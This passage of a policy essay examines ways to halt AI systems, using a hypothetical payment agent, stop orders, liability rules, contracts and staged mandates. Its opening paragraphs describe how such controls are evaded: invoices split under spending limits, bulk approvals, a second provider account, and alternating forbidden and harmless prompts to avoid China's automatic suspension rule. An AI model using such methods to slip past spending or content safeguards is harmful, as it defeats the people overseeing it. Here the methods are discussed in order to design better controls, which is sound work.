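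Each rule can be evaded in a different way. Managers may approve payments in bulk without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. A log would show the importer that somebody approved 40 payments in one minute, but it would not prevent this. A thief can evade an automatic stop by splitting a bill. The agent spends $20,000 on a normal day, so four fake invoices for $4,900 each would fit under both limits and cost the importer $19,600. The importer's staff could also open an account with a second provider, which would have its own daily limit.

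Perez reports that under China's technical requirements from 2024, a provider of AI services must automatically suspend the access of a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. The rule is easy to state and test, but a user who learns it can avoid suspension by alternating forbidden requests with harmless ones and stopping after four forbidden requests in a day. The rule also shows that an automatic stop can serve purposes other than safety, since China's AI rules are designed largely to control information.

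A designer must also decide what happens when a safety system fails to respond. In its 1898 rule book, London's Metropolitan Railway required drivers who ran over a small explosive warning device on the rail to stop, then proceed cautiously, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A payment agent could likewise hold large payments whenever it lost contact with the program that checked its limits. A technical failure would then cause delays instead of unlimited spending.

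### Public stop orders

A stop order lets an official act when a firm will not, which addresses the lack of authority described in Perez's study. Aviation has a well-developed version of this power. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model in March 2019 without waiting for investigators to establish the cause. It allowed aircraft already in the air to land first. Each aircraft could fly again only after receiving the repairs the agency specified.

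A financial regulator could similarly order the importer's provider to suspend one faulty version of its agent. The order should define a safe halt, because stopping a system can itself cause harm. In July 2013, an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine as railway instructions directed. The engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Halting a payment agent would probably do less harm, but it might leave wages unpaid, or orders already placed with no money to cover them.

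A mistaken order to halt all 10,000 customers' agents would cost much more than a mistaken limit on one importer. If each late payment caused $10 of harm, the order would cost $2 million a day. Perez recommends that orders identify the specific activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire unless officials show again that they are necessary.

Firms can challenge such orders in court, and a broad order is easier to attack. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew it and issued another with much the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so a halt can cause economic harm even after it ends.

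The importer's provider might instead rename the suspended agent or move customers to a nearly identical version. An order covering any version with the same fault would prevent this, but officials would need the technical skill to recognise the fault.

### Liability and safe harbours

Legal liability can give firms a reason to use a stop that the law leaves under their control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that Illinois and New York expressly deny people the right to sue under their new frontier AI laws. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, although the law lets certain employees sue over retaliation. The Illinois Act leaves rights under other laws intact, so an injured person might still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

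Such a claim can be difficult to prove. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says a court may have to separate the effects of the model, the customer's data and each company's management of the system. Logs would help the court do this. The importer should probably bear much of the loss if its manager approved a fake invoice, and the provider should if the agent exceeded a limit the provider had promised to enforce.

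A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal consequences if it follows specified steps. California and Illinois let developers comply with all or part of their frontier AI laws by meeting equivalent federal rules, if officials designate any. Illinois accepts only federal rules that include independent audits. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would let some developers instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code, or reach an agreement with a federal agency.

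These clauses spare a developer from following two similar sets of rules. Protecting firms from lawsuits by injured customers would be a much larger concession. If the importer's provider received that protection simply for having a spending limit, it could set the limit uselessly high. The law could instead protect the provider only if tests and records showed that a reasonable limit had worked. This would also encourage it to keep good evidence.

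### Contracts that require a stop

Even without a law, customers can ask AI suppliers for the ability to stop their systems. Bhargava reports that some companies already do, partly because large companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on an AI feature. She also warns that these controls are costly to build. A big retailer may be able to insist on them, but the furniture importer probably has to accept the provider's standard terms.

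A government that buys thousands of payment agents could use its purchase contracts to require a tested shutdown, logs of exceptions and a deadline for responding to emergencies. Once a provider had built these for the government, it could offer them to other customers at little extra cost. But the contracts would not bind providers that never sold to the government, and a provider that did might reserve the better controls for its largest clients.

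Several companies may need to cooperate to halt one agent, so their contracts should specify who must act. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance. But Perez notes that the clause does not cover their obligations to each other when the system must stop. A contract for the importer's agent could require the bank to freeze scheduled payments within a minute of an authenticated request from the provider.

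California already uses licences to enforce a stop. Under its AI Transparency Act, a company that licenses out an AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system. Perez calls this the closest American equivalent to a stop, though the same system can continue running for other customers. Lawmakers could apply this method to customers who disable a payment agent's spending limit.

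### Mandates that arrive in stages or expire

A new mandate may require skills that very few people have. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date for Illinois's audits gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to develop them. Vietnam's new law gives AI systems that were already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. Authorities can still halt dangerous systems during that time.

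Other rules need an end date because the government has to act before it has good evidence. Transport Canada issued an emergency order on parked trains 17 days after the Lac-Mégantic disaster and set it to expire at the end of that year. An expiry date makes officials reconsider a hasty rule, but a useful protection may lapse if they are busy or an industry lobbies against renewal. California's SB 53 takes a milder approach. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The law stays in force during these reviews.

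A regulator unsure about payment agents could require the automatic $5,000 stop for half of a provider's new customers, chosen at random, and the manager's approval for the other half. The rule would expire after two years unless the regulator published the losses and delays in both groups and found good reason to renew it. If each customer received one fake invoice every five years, 1,000 customers would receive about 400 in two years. This should be enough to show whether managers really miss half of them, which would largely decide whether the automatic stop was worthwhile.
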